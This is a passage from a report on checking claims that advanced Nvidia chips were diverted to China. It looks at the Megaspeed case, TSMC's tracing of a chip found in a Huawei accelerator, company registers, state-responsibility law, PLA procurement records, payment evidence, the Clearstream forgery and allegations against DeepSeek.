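The best public test of customs data against a manufacturer's count concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power from data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. Thairath's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which retells a Bloomberg investigation, traces Megaspeed to 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. In 2023, 7Road sold its Singapore subsidiary to a company controlled by Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang. That November, her company sold the subsidiary to a shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, who became its chief executive. Four days later, Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner.

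Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion, about 800 times as much. Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025) reports that Bloomberg took the import figures from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by a vendor called Big Trade Data. More than half of the chips were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. C4ADS and others have since repeated the $4.6 billion figure, but they cite the press, so they don't independently confirm it.

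Nvidia gave US officials its own count of the chips that its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed. Bloomberg found that this count was 50,000 lower than the recorded imports, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). If the two counts cover the same period, Nvidia's is about 86,000, or 37% below the recorded imports.

It is unclear what those 86,000 chips represent. Stanciuc describes a count of sales, whereas Epoch AI describes the shortfall as chips missing from Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres. If the figure counts sales, Nvidia did not know about some of Megaspeed's purchases. If it counts chips that Nvidia's staff catalogued on their visits, Nvidia may have known about the others but been unable to find them.

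The staff probably did not see 86,000 chips in the data centres. Cryptopolitan reports that they saw only a few thousand Blackwells there. Blackwells made up more than half of the 136,000 imports, so there were fewer than 68,000 older chips. Even if the staff saw all of those, they would have seen little more than 70,000 chips in total. The rest of Nvidia's count must have come from warehouses or sales records, unless it covers a shorter period than the customs figure.

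Megaspeed's internal documents give a third total of $13.3 billion in contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). That is nearly three times the customs figure, but contracted hardware may not have been delivered. Some of the transactions were with a subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, which rents capacity from Megaspeed. The total might therefore count the same servers twice, once when Megaspeed bought them and once when it leased them out.

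The documents also help to explain how such a small company could afford the chips. They include $3.6 billion in deposits from the Alibaba unit, according to *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Payment by a Chinese customer would be a warning sign in an ordinary export sale, but here it also fits a rental business. US rules allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad until November 2026.

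### What Nvidia found when it looked

Nvidia has consistently said it found no evidence of diversion. In mid-November 2025 it said its visits had confirmed that the chips its partners shipped to Megaspeed were "where they are supposed to be". A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of them and would visit again.

This could be true even though the staff saw so few Blackwells. Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when a US permit system for Southeast Asia was due to start. A company that buys in a rush may not have room to install everything. Nvidia said it had also inspected warehouses and found no sign that the hardware there had gone to China. But it did not disclose how many chips it found, which could have settled much of the dispute, and it declined to say whether the chips in storage covered the shortfall.

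Nvidia told Washington that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware, according to Stanciuc. Nvidia declined to comment. The equipment might have moved after the visit, or an operator might have known the tenant by another name. The leases and visitor logs for those two sites would show whether Nvidia's staff had been there and whose machines they saw.

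Electricity bills would help locate chips that were running. Nvidia rates its eight-chip DGX H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 50,000 chips in similar servers would need up to about 64 megawatts, not including cooling. Chips still in crates use no power, so checking for them requires opening the crates.

Teter acknowledged that Nvidia had not physically checked every chip at Megaspeed and could not rule out small-scale or later diversion, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away'* (2026). Inspectors can detect a large loss by checking a small random sample. Fifty thousand chips would fill 6,250 eight-chip servers. If these were packed one per crate and a tenth of the crates held dummies, opening 29 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy. Small losses are much harder to find. If only seven crates held dummies, inspectors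 would have to open about 2,200 for the same chance. Both calculations assume that the inspectors choose which crates to open.

Teter also indicated that in 2025 he might not have seen it as a sign of smuggling if as many as 50 Blackwells could not be located, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). Fifty chips are less than 0.04% of Megaspeed's recorded imports, and clerical errors could easily account for them. An inspector enforcing a cap would have to take the gap more seriously, because 50 Blackwells have the computing power of more than 100 H100s, over half the remaining allowance of a state that was 200 H100s below its cap.

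### Three dates for one sales ban

Nvidia eventually put Megaspeed on its no-sell list, but accounts of when this happened differ by four months.

| Date of ban | Who gave it | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | US authorities and an Nvidia spokesman | Nvidia's own choice |
| July 2025 | Jensen Huang, to the Senate | Megaspeed would not let Nvidia's staff look inside some boxes |
| October 2025 | Teter, under oath | Megaspeed denied Nvidia access to its Malaysian facilities |

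October has the best support, because Teter says he ordered the ban himself and is "certain" that it happened that month. Huang told senators that he had learned the reason for the ban only that week (Forlini, 2026, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes*). Two days earlier, he could not tell House members how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or why it had stopped selling to the company, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026).

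All the reports of the June date could have the same origin, even though the date may look well supported. Stanciuc reported it, citing an Nvidia spokesman, a week before Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) attributed it to US authorities. Teter said that, as far as he knew, neither the Justice Department nor the Commerce Department had consulted Nvidia before giving the date. He suggested that officials might have read it in the press.

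Teter's memory could be wrong too. In mid-November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and that the answer was no. That is an odd thing to emphasise if Nvidia had already imposed a ban. A log of changes to the no-sell list should show the real date and would be better evidence than anyone's recollection.

Teter recalled that Megaspeed had told Nvidia's staff they could not open crates because the Malaysian government was inspecting the facility. That explanation also needs checking, and Malaysian officials would know whether there was an inspection. According to Stanciuc, Teter later gave a White House official a different reason for ending the relationship, the bad publicity around Alice Huang.

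According to Malaysian trade records, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. All three dates put the ban before these imports. Systems using the GB300, a late Blackwell model, were new in 2025, and the cloud company CoreWeave announced the first installation in July. If the ban began in June, Nvidia probably released most of Megaspeed's chips to a server maker after it, but if the ban began in October, the server maker could already have had them in stock.

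Teter testified that Nvidia does not automatically tell server makers when it adds a company to the list. So even if Nvidia had stopped its own sales to Megaspeed, a server maker could have filled Megaspeed's order without knowing about the ban.

The November imports might also correspond to an order in Megaspeed's own documents, an $804 million purchase of GB300s from a supplier linked to Inspur, a Chinese server maker. The price is 2% more than the imports' customs value, but only serial numbers could confirm that both figures describe the same machines.

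### What could explain the missing 50,000

Several explanations are still open, and more than one may be true.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Problem with it | What would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chips were in warehouses | Megaspeed bought most of them in a rush before May 2025 | Nvidia has not said how many it found there | A count of opened crates, with serial numbers |
| Nvidia's count left out some sales | Megaspeed bought from other companies, not directly from Nvidia | Nvidia can see its server makers' customers | Sales records from every server maker |
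| The counts cover different periods | The customs total runs to November 2025 | The November chips are only about a third of the gap | The closing date of Nvidia's count |
| The customs total is too high | Chips that moved from Malaysia to Indonesia could appear in both countries' imports | Nobody has shown double counting on this scale | The original declarations |
| Nvidia and customs counted different units | A GB300 module joins two graphics chips to an ordinary processor | This would not affect the older chips | The unit used in each record |
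| Megaspeed resold the chips lawfully | Customers in the region wanted them | No known buyer has come forward | Resale contracts and delivery records |
| Someone sent the chips to China | Prosecutors now allege diversion on Megaspeed's behalf | No public record traces the missing chips there | Serial numbers read from machines in China |

The difference in dates has received too little attention. If Nvidia finished its count before the November shipment arrived, the 17,544 chips in that shipment would account for 35% of the gap without any improper transfer. The remaining 32,000 or so would still need an explanation.

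In December 2025, Bloomberg reported no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China, and Malaysia's trade ministry said it had none either. The case that some chips were diverted has since grown stronger, mainly because of a criminal indictment, but it is still unclear how many of the missing chips diversion could explain.

In the Megaspeed case, Nvidia's count differed by tens of thousands of chips from a customs file that nobody has suggested was forged. A manufacturer's lack of any record of an alleged sale may therefore not mean that someone invented the sale. Before treating a missing entry as evidence of fabrication, a checker should test the manufacturer's records with sales that certainly took place, just as they would test a customs database.

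### The blacklist and the December indictment

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six affiliates in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to its Entity List, a list of parties to whom nobody may send US-controlled goods without a licence. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government usually refuses such licences. Listing a company requires reasonable cause to believe that it is acting against US interests, a much lower standard than proof at trial, so the listing is weak evidence about how many chips went where.

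The listing could also make later checks harder. After Nvidia's sales ban, the Commerce Department had allowed it to keep sending Megaspeed spare parts and replacements. Each request would normally identify a faulty machine and an address. If the listing stops these deliveries, investigators may lose one of the few records of where the chips were after the first sale.

Megaspeed announced an audit of all its restricted chips in November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The audit's value will depend on who chooses the auditor and whether the auditor can open any crate. It is worth asking who chooses because a defendant in the Supermicro case allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor.

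The Department of Justice's December indictment in the Supermicro case accuses Sam Shao of financing purchases of Nvidia servers for Megaspeed and its customers, and of coordinating the servers' shipment to China. One of Shao's companies makes components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Prosecutors also say that some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military. The indictment does not charge Megaspeed or accuse Nvidia of taking part.

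The case involves more than 1,000 servers, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). If each held eight chips, that would be over 8,000 chips, or about a sixth of the 50,000. These may not be the missing chips, because Shao allegedly ordered through front companies. Customs records might name one of those companies or another buyer, which would leave the servers out of Megaspeed's 136,000 recorded imports. Megaspeed's total purchases would then be larger than Bloomberg's figure, and the gap would remain unexplained. Investigators could settle this by comparing the serial numbers of Shao's servers with those in Megaspeed's import papers.

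### How TSMC traced a chip inside a Huawei product

Checkers can also start with a chip instead of a document. In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart to study them, dismantled an Ascend 910B, an AI accelerator from the Chinese company Huawei. It found a chip made by TSMC, although Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019 and TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020.

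TechInsights told TSMC, which notified the US government. TSMC makes chips to its customers' designs and keeps records of each design and who ordered it. In October 2024, Reuters reported that the chip matched one TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with the bitcoin-equipment maker Bitmain. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei and said it had given TSMC a report proving this. In January 2025, BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List.

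The match is strong evidence because it would be extremely hard to fake. A forger can print any number on a label, but a chip's circuitry comes from a particular set of manufacturing masks, and TSMC knew which customer's order it had used those masks for. To plant this evidence, a forger would have needed an actual chip from Sophgo's order.

TSMC's records could identify Sophgo as the customer, but they could not show how its chips reached Huawei or who at Sophgo knew. One dismantled accelerator also could not show how many chips had taken the same route. Outside researchers later estimated the total at between two and three million. TSMC's order book would set an upper limit on that total, since Huawei could not have received more chips of that design than TSMC made.

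The same method would work less well for an H100. Sophgo's design had a single customer, so identifying the design also identified the buyer, whereas Nvidia sells the same H100 to customers all over the world. Taking one apart would confirm the model, but the checker would still need a serial number to find the first buyer. A photograph of an H100 in a laboratory in X is weak evidence without a legible serial number and a record of who took the picture and where.

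### What Nvidia and its government stand to gain

Nvidia has good reasons to prefer finding no diversion. Megaspeed was one of its largest customers in Southeast Asia, and evidence of smuggling could lead to penalties or tighter export rules. After the Huawei discovery, Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might have to pay a penalty of $1 billion or more. A manufacturer's report that its own goods were diverted is therefore more persuasive than a statement that every chip is in place, which needs more support, such as the underlying list of serial numbers and sites.

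Nvidia also missed warning signs that outsiders later spotted. Teter testified that Nvidia's review of Megaspeed as a prospective customer found nothing worrying in the company's ownership or lack of revenue, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026). The transcript excerpts in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript* (2026) include a question about whether it surprised Teter that the media knew more about Nvidia's customers than Nvidia did.

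The conflict of interest is unusually personal in this case. Jensen Huang has admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, who is no relation, and he testified that it lasted from late 2024 to early 2026. US officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence. China has denied the espionage claims, and Jensen Huang says he did not believe she was an agent. When the House committees asked Teter whether Huang had wanted him to contact the US government about Megaspeed as a favour to her, he replied that one "must consider the possibility".

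In 2025 Teter asked BIS about its investigation of Megaspeed. Officials told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an open case. He also told Megaspeed's lawyer about his conversations with BIS, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. He may have meant no harm, but a checker should not tell a manufacturer which serial numbers or sites are under suspicion if the manufacturer may tell the suspect. The control numbers help here too, because they hide which entries are under suspicion.

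The Commerce Department later stopped its inquiry, and reports differ on why. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, cites New York Times reporting that links the halt to Teter's intervention. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) gives a more routine explanation, a request from the Justice Department. Prosecutors often ask another agency to stand aside while they build a criminal case. The halt could have followed Teter's intervention without being caused by it.

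The US government also has power over Nvidia, which creates the opposite risk. The Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over information, about both Megaspeed and the Supermicro servers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in probe*. The subpoenas give American investigators access to information that no outsider has. But if the United States accused another state of hiding chips, that state could object that the main evidence came from a company that needs American export licences, and that American officials had chosen which records to release.

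A manufacturer could reduce both risks by publishing a cryptographic hash of its shipping ledger each month, before any dispute begins. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and it would not reveal the customers' names. If an accusation came later, the company could give the ledger to an examiner, who would recompute the hash to check whether anyone had altered the ledger since that month. This would not reveal entries that were false from the start, so the examiner would still need to compare the ledger with the server makers' lists.

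## Company registers, payments and tenders: linking a purchase to a state

A manufacturer can often name the first company that bought a chip, but an accusation against a state also needs evidence that the company was buying for that state. In the Johor example, the only link between X and the shell company Tanjung Lark is that the company's director used to work at a state laboratory. A checker would start with the official record that names the director.

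### What a company register can confirm

A company register is a government's list of the companies formed under its law. The registrar gives each new company a number and a date of formation, so an official extract is good evidence of the company's existence and age. Most other entries come from the company itself, or from an agent it pays to handle its paperwork.

| Entry in Tanjung Lark's extract | What a registrar typically checks | What it leaves open |
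|---|---|---|
| Name, number and date of formation | The registrar approves or assigns them | Whether the company does any business |
| Registered address | The form has an address on it | Whether anyone works there |
| Director | An identity document, in many countries | Whether the director takes orders from someone else |
| Shareholders | The form is complete | Whether they hold the shares for someone else |
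| Line of business | The company has chosen a category | What the company really does |

Addresses are unreliable even for buyers that a government has approved. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* describes a New York Times investigation of two firms with US permission to buy H200s. The offices at their addresses were empty, and the buildings' receptionists did not know the companies.

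Some company registrars have begun to check more of the information they receive. Britain's registrar had little power to reject false information until March 2024, and new directors there have had to prove their identity since November 2025. That makes it harder to appoint an invented person, but it doesn't reveal a nominee, a real person who holds an office or shares on someone else's behalf. Using a nominee is often lawful. Singapore, for example, requires every company to have a director who lives there, so many foreign owners hire a nominee.

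The fraud case that Singapore opened in 2025 over server purchases shows how far control of a company can differ from formal roles. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), investigations established that Li Ming controlled the company Luxuriate Your Life. Li allegedly told Supermicro that he was an employee and that the company would keep the servers and lease them out. Another charge accuses him of helping the director of a different company to neglect a director's duties. The courts have not yet decided these charges. The police based their claim about control on an investigation, not on a register extract.

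### Tracing the people behind a company

The beneficial owner of a company is the person who ultimately owns or controls it. To find that person, a checker looks up the shareholders, then the shareholders of any company among them, and continues until only people or public bodies remain. Many countries require companies to identify anyone who holds more than 25%.

However, a percentage interest may not reflect control. Suppose a Hong Kong company owns 60% of Tanjung Lark, and a state fund in X owns 40% of the Hong Kong company. Multiplying the two gives the fund a 24% interest in Tanjung Lark, just under the usual threshold. But if hundreds of small investors own the rest of the Hong Kong company and never vote, the fund controls that company and, through it, Tanjung Lark. If a single rival owns the other 60%, the fund may not control either company.

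Outsiders often cannot find out who ultimately controls a company. Singapore and Hong Kong keep their records of company controllers closed to the public. The European Union's highest court ended automatic public access to such records in 2022, and in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners to it. C4ADS could say only that Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China.

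American registration does not guarantee American ownership either. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports a CBS News finding that some US-based companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. Anyone relying on the November 2026 export rule's exception for American parent companies has to trace the ownership first.

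A company's earlier register entries can reveal more than its current one. *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the data company WireScreen, covers 374 firms connected with Chinese military purchases of computing equipment, from listed national companies to one-employee shells that existed only to bid for a single blacklisted buyer. Some had switched from food trading to GPU distribution in a day, and some had changed owners in step with the buyer's purchasing cycle. Every Chinese company has an 18-character code that stays the same when its name changes, so a checker can link a chip seller to its earlier record as a food trader. WireScreen also found sixty-four-fold increases in capital. In China, registered capital can include money that shareholders have promised but not yet paid, so an increase may not show that a company could afford the goods.

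None of these signs shows whether a smuggler or an accuser set up the shell company. Someone who wanted to blame X could register a real company and appoint a director with past ties to the laboratory, perhaps without that person's knowledge, and every register extract would be authentic.

A checker should therefore ask for the full filing history with dates. If the director joined Tanjung Lark in May 2026, the link to the laboratory did not exist in March, when the invoice was supposedly written. The agent that formed the company may also be able to help, because many countries require agents to identify their customers and keep the records. Those records may show who gave the instructions and which account the fee came from. If the money came from someone connected to the accuser, the extract is evidence against the accusation.

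### When a purchase counts as the state's

Even if the register is accurate and the director really runs the company, state X has not necessarily bought anything. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the relevant rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. International courts treat many of them as binding custom, although the articles are not a treaty. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Private conduct is not normally attributable to a state.

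| Article | Conduct that counts as the state's | What would satisfy it in the Johor example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Acts of a state organ, such as a ministry or an army unit | The laboratory is part of X's government and ordered the servers itself |
| 5 | Acts of a body that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, when it acts in that capacity | A corporation with a legal mandate to equip X's army ordered them |
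| 7 | Acts of such an organ or body in its official capacity, even if it exceeds its authority | The laboratory ordered them against its ministry's instructions |
| 8 | Acts of people who are in fact following the state's instructions, or acting under its direction or control | The laboratory told Tanjung Lark's director to buy them |
| 11 | Conduct that the state acknowledges and adopts as its own | X's government declares that the purchase was its own |

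An investigator must first show who controls Tanjung Lark, which may require emails and bank mandates as well as register entries. The investigator must then connect that person to a state body. A former job there is weak evidence, since people leave laboratories to work for themselves, and a current contract or regular payments would be much stronger. The last step, connecting the state body to the purchase, is usually the hardest because it requires evidence that the body ordered the purchase or received the servers.

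The International Court of Justice has interpreted "control" narrowly. In 1986 it found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it did not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States because there was no proof that the United States had effective control of the operations involved. A UN war-crimes tribunal proposed a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups in 1999, but the International Court declined to use it for state responsibility in 2007. Under the stricter test, proof that X had invested in Tanjung Lark would not be enough without evidence that X directed or controlled the purchase. The Commission's commentary similarly treats state-owned companies as separate from the state unless they exercise governmental authority or the state directs the conduct in question.

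Suppose a private smuggler buys the 64 servers with no buyer arranged and offers them to the laboratory a month later. The smuggler's purchase is not X's act under any of these articles. But if the laboratory is a state organ and takes the servers, X is responsible for the acquisition, which could breach a future cap on computing capacity.

These rules favour a state that buys through intermediaries and puts nothing in writing. A treaty could remove that advantage by counting every advanced chip on a party's territory, whoever bought it. Inspectors would then only have to prove where the chips were. But a state would also be responsible for chips it knew nothing about, and a rival could put it in breach by sending some there.

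### What buyers' own notices prove

A tender, a public invitation to suppliers to bid, can make it much easier to identify a state buyer. When an army unit publishes one in its own name, the buyer is a state organ, so investigators don't need to trace the owners of a shell company. It is harder to establish whether the purchase went ahead.

| Record | What it establishes, if authentic | What it leaves open |
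|---|---|---|
| Tender notice | The buyer wanted the goods | Whether anyone could supply them |
| Award notice | The buyer chose a supplier and a price | Whether the parties signed a contract |
| Signed contract | The supplier agreed to deliver | Whether it did |
| Acceptance report | An official recorded that the goods had arrived | Whether they matched the description |
| Inventory with serial numbers | The buyer listed particular machines | Whether they are still there |

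WireScreen's study, published on 1 June 2026, covers more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 list a specific accelerator. The A100, under US export control since October 2022, appears in 177 of those, and the H100 in 58. The buyers come from every major service branch of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

The title of WireScreen's announcement claims more than tenders and awards can support when it says that the PLA "has been acquiring" the chips. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* is more careful, although the publication shares a founder with WireScreen, and notes that the records do not show whether controlled goods reached the military. For example, Sitonholy, a company in Tianjin, won a 780,000-yuan PLA contract for accelerators in 2022, but no record shows whether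 it delivered them. The US government sanctioned Sitonholy in 2024 for acquiring American goods to support the PLA, which makes delivery more plausible but does not prove it.

Counting records can also overstate the number of purchases. WireScreen found failed tenders and shortages among suppliers, and a buyer whose tender fails may publish another for the same machines. If the second tender succeeds, an award notice may follow, so one purchase could leave three records.

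It is hard to infer the number of chips from the largest contract in the study, which was for a 474-node computing cluster. The National University of Defense Technology, on the Entity List since 2015, awarded the contract to the distributor Digital China for 395.99 million yuan, or about $55 million. That is roughly $116,000 per node, less than half the unit price in the Thailand purchase order for eight-H100 servers. The lower price suggests that many of the nodes held fewer than eight chips, or chips cheaper than the H100, so an estimate of 3,792 chips, based on eight per node, could be too high.

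Some notices hide the chips or the buyer. One PLA unit included four Nvidia workstations in a construction contract. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) describes American accelerators inside servers that the records present as domestic products. Other notices conceal the purchaser's name, which The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* treats as a general sign of a sensitive, state-controlled organisation. That assumption is reasonable for a chart of many contracts, but it is not enough to attribute any one contract to a particular army unit.

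The PLA can also rent computing power instead of buying chips. Its logistics force awarded Paratera, a commercial computing company, a 20 million yuan contract for GPU time. Such a contract can let the army use controlled chips it does not own, so a cap on ownership would not cover that use.

University purchases are often small and specific. Baptista (2026), in *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan, according to a record dated 21 October 2026 on the university's website. The university researches military aircraft and missiles and has been on the Entity List since 2001. The chips were for its management school. The supplier was Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, a little-known company for which Reuters could find no contact details.

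Baptista notes that Chinese law requires public buyers to verify that a supplier can fulfil an order before they announce the winner. An award is therefore better evidence that the goods existed than a tender is. It still does not show that they were delivered, and the records contained little about where the chips had come from.

C4ADS examined contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and counted at least 56 restricted chips, worth about $1.7 million, that universities and research institutions had procured. Its four published examples vary in strength as evidence of a purchase. The state-owned China Academy of Information and Communications Technology had awarded a contract for four A100s. Shanghai Maritime University had only issued a tender, which C4ADS labels as not yet awarded, for two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards. If the total of 56 includes those twelve, more than a fifth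 of the chips were not yet under contract. The other two examples, one for networking equipment with a Huawei server and one for a facial recognition server, do not name an AI accelerator.

C4ADS also connects buyers to the defence industry. Shanghai Maritime University, for example, has supplied a marine design institute ultimately owned by a state shipbuilder that makes military vessels. This gives investigators a reason to ask about the chips, but according to the tender, they are for remote control of a container terminal. A university's past work for a defence institute does not show that the institute will use the university's new computers.

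Several groups have searched the same kinds of records. For a 2024 New York Times investigation, C4ADS searched more than 100,000 procurement documents and found 12 state-affiliated buyers. Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026) quotes a CNN finding that at least six blacklisted universities had reported buying restricted chips, two of them within the previous few months. Northwestern Polytechnical may be one of those two, so these totals may overlap and can't be reliably added.

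Nvidia has called it "silly" to suggest that the PLA relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs". That statement disputes the army's dependence on the chips, but not the authenticity of the notices. A state can also breach a cap with hardware it does not depend on.

A fake tender notice would be hard to sustain if the checker looked for the original. Anyone can edit a screenshot, but the accuser would have to explain why neither the official website nor an independent web archive had the page. A missing page does not prove forgery, because buyers do remove sensitive notices. The losing bidders may remember the tender, and they are less likely than the winner or the buyer to have something to hide.

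### Payments and the Clearstream lists

A payment can help establish both delivery and attribution because the banks at both ends keep their own records of it. Since 2018, SWIFT payment messages have included a unique reference that every bank along the route passes on. A checker with legal authority could use the reference from the alleged $17.92 million payment to ask the seller's bank for the amount, date and sender.

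A matching answer would show that someone paid, but the Thailand deposit showed that payment does not prove the goods arrived. The sender's name may not be enough to attribute the purchase to a state either. In the ALX case, payments from China contradicted the export papers but did not prove that a government was the customer. Money that originated in a laboratory's own account would be far better evidence against X than its former employee's career.

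The Singapore charges concern money traced in the other direction, to the people who allegedly profited. The police say that Alan Wei, one of the accused, received about S$5.8 million in personal bank accounts, and that about S$3.2 million of it was criminal benefit. They also froze a house worth about S$55 million. These records may show who gained from the server sales, but they cannot show who used the servers.

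Forged financial records have led to serious accusations before. In spring 2004 an anonymous informer sent lists of supposed accounts at Clearstream to Renaud Van Ruymbeke, a French judge investigating corruption (Siemes, 2010). Clearstream is a Luxembourg clearing house, which settles trades between banks and keeps accounts for them. The lists implicated prominent people in kickbacks from the sale of French frigates to Taiwan. The best known was Nicolas Sarkozy, who became president in 2007.

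The Clearstream forgery was effective because much of it was real. An auditor had copied the company's genuine client lists, and someone later added names to them. A checker who tested a few entries at random might have found only authentic ones. The right test was to compare the disputed entries with Clearstream's own files, which contained no such accounts. The judge soon found the allegations false, according to The Irish Times' *France awaits verdict in Clearstream case*.

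Clearstream's answer needed support because two books had already accused the company of money laundering, an accusation it denied. Its customers are financial institutions, so money for a politician should also have left traces at another bank. An examiner of an AI-chip payment should likewise compare records from the seller's bank with those from the buyer's.

Establishing who was responsible took much longer. In 2010 a French court convicted Jean-Louis Gergorin, a former executive of the aerospace group EADS, of false accusation and his associate Imad Lahoud of forgery, The Connexion reported. The court cleared Dominique de Villepin, a former prime minister whom prosecutors had accused of complicity. A state falsely accused over chips might clear its name fairly quickly but wait years to learn who forged the evidence.

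Bank secrecy can slow even the first step. An order of Luxembourg's chambre du conseil (2010), a court chamber that rules on requests from foreign investigators, concerns bank files that Van Ruymbeke sought in July 2009, apparently in another case. Police seized documents from a bank and the financial regulator between that month and March 2010. The prosecutor did not ask the chamber for permission to send them to France until 28 April 2010. A dispute over AI chips could lead to sanctions in less time, so a treaty would need to give examiners faster access to payment records.

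### DeepSeek's alleged shell companies

The most prominent public claim about shell companies and AI chips did not identify the shell companies. In June 2025 an unnamed senior US State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had "sought to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade export controls". The official also said that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100 chips and was helping China's military and intelligence services. The reports in the Taipei Times (2025) and NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls* both come from that interview.

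The claim came without an invoice, register extract or payment record. The official declined to describe the shell companies further or to say whether DeepSeek had succeeded in evading the controls. A checker therefore had nothing to look up, and DeepSeek could not have disproved the claim by disclosing a particular company's accounts.

DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions about its chips. Nvidia said its review indicated that DeepSeek had used "lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100". The H800 was a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for China and could sell there until the rules tightened in October 2023. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that it had trained its R1 model on 512 H800s. That agrees with Nvidia's account, but it covers only one model and could be true even if DeepSeek also owned smuggled H100s. Three people told Reuters that it did have some, though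 far fewer than the 50,000 that a rival's chief executive had claimed.

Later accusations concern different chips and, where they describe a route at all, a different one.

| Who made the claim | Chips | Alleged route |
|---|---|---|
| State Department official, June 2025 | H100s | Shell companies in Southeast Asia |
| Three people who spoke to Reuters, June 2025 | H100s | None given |
| Six people who spoke to The Information | Several thousand Blackwells | Data centres abroad, then into China in pieces |
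| Trump administration official, February 2026 | Blackwells | Declined to say |

The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* gives the most detail. Its sources said smugglers had the servers installed in countries where the sale was legal, then dismantled them for shipment to China. According to *DeepSeek Accused of Using Smuggled NVIDIA Chips*, Nvidia called the scheme "farfetched" and said it had seen no substantiation. Taking servers apart is plausible, since Hao Global dealt in separate H100 boards, but Nvidia was right that nobody had published proof.

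The official who spoke in February 2026 said that the Blackwells were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, Arab News reported. That location is more useful than an unnamed shell company because inspectors could visit it. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reported that the official would not say how the US government knew, but predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs that it had used American chips. If DeepSeek did remove them, their absence could not help to clear the company.

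Together these reports make it more likely that DeepSeek obtained some restricted chips. They do little to support the original claim about shell companies, because none names one. Readers also cannot tell how independent the reports are, since the same officials may have spoken to more than one news organisation.

The Singapore police statement of July 2026 on the server fraud case does not mention DeepSeek or any foreign government. Local media had connected the case to DeepSeek in early 2025, when prosecutors put the transactions at US$390 million, but Singapore's law minister declined to speculate, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions*.

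*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June 2026 that a panel of US agencies had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, but that the administration was holding off to avoid friction with Beijing. Readers can therefore infer little from the delay about the strength of the evidence.

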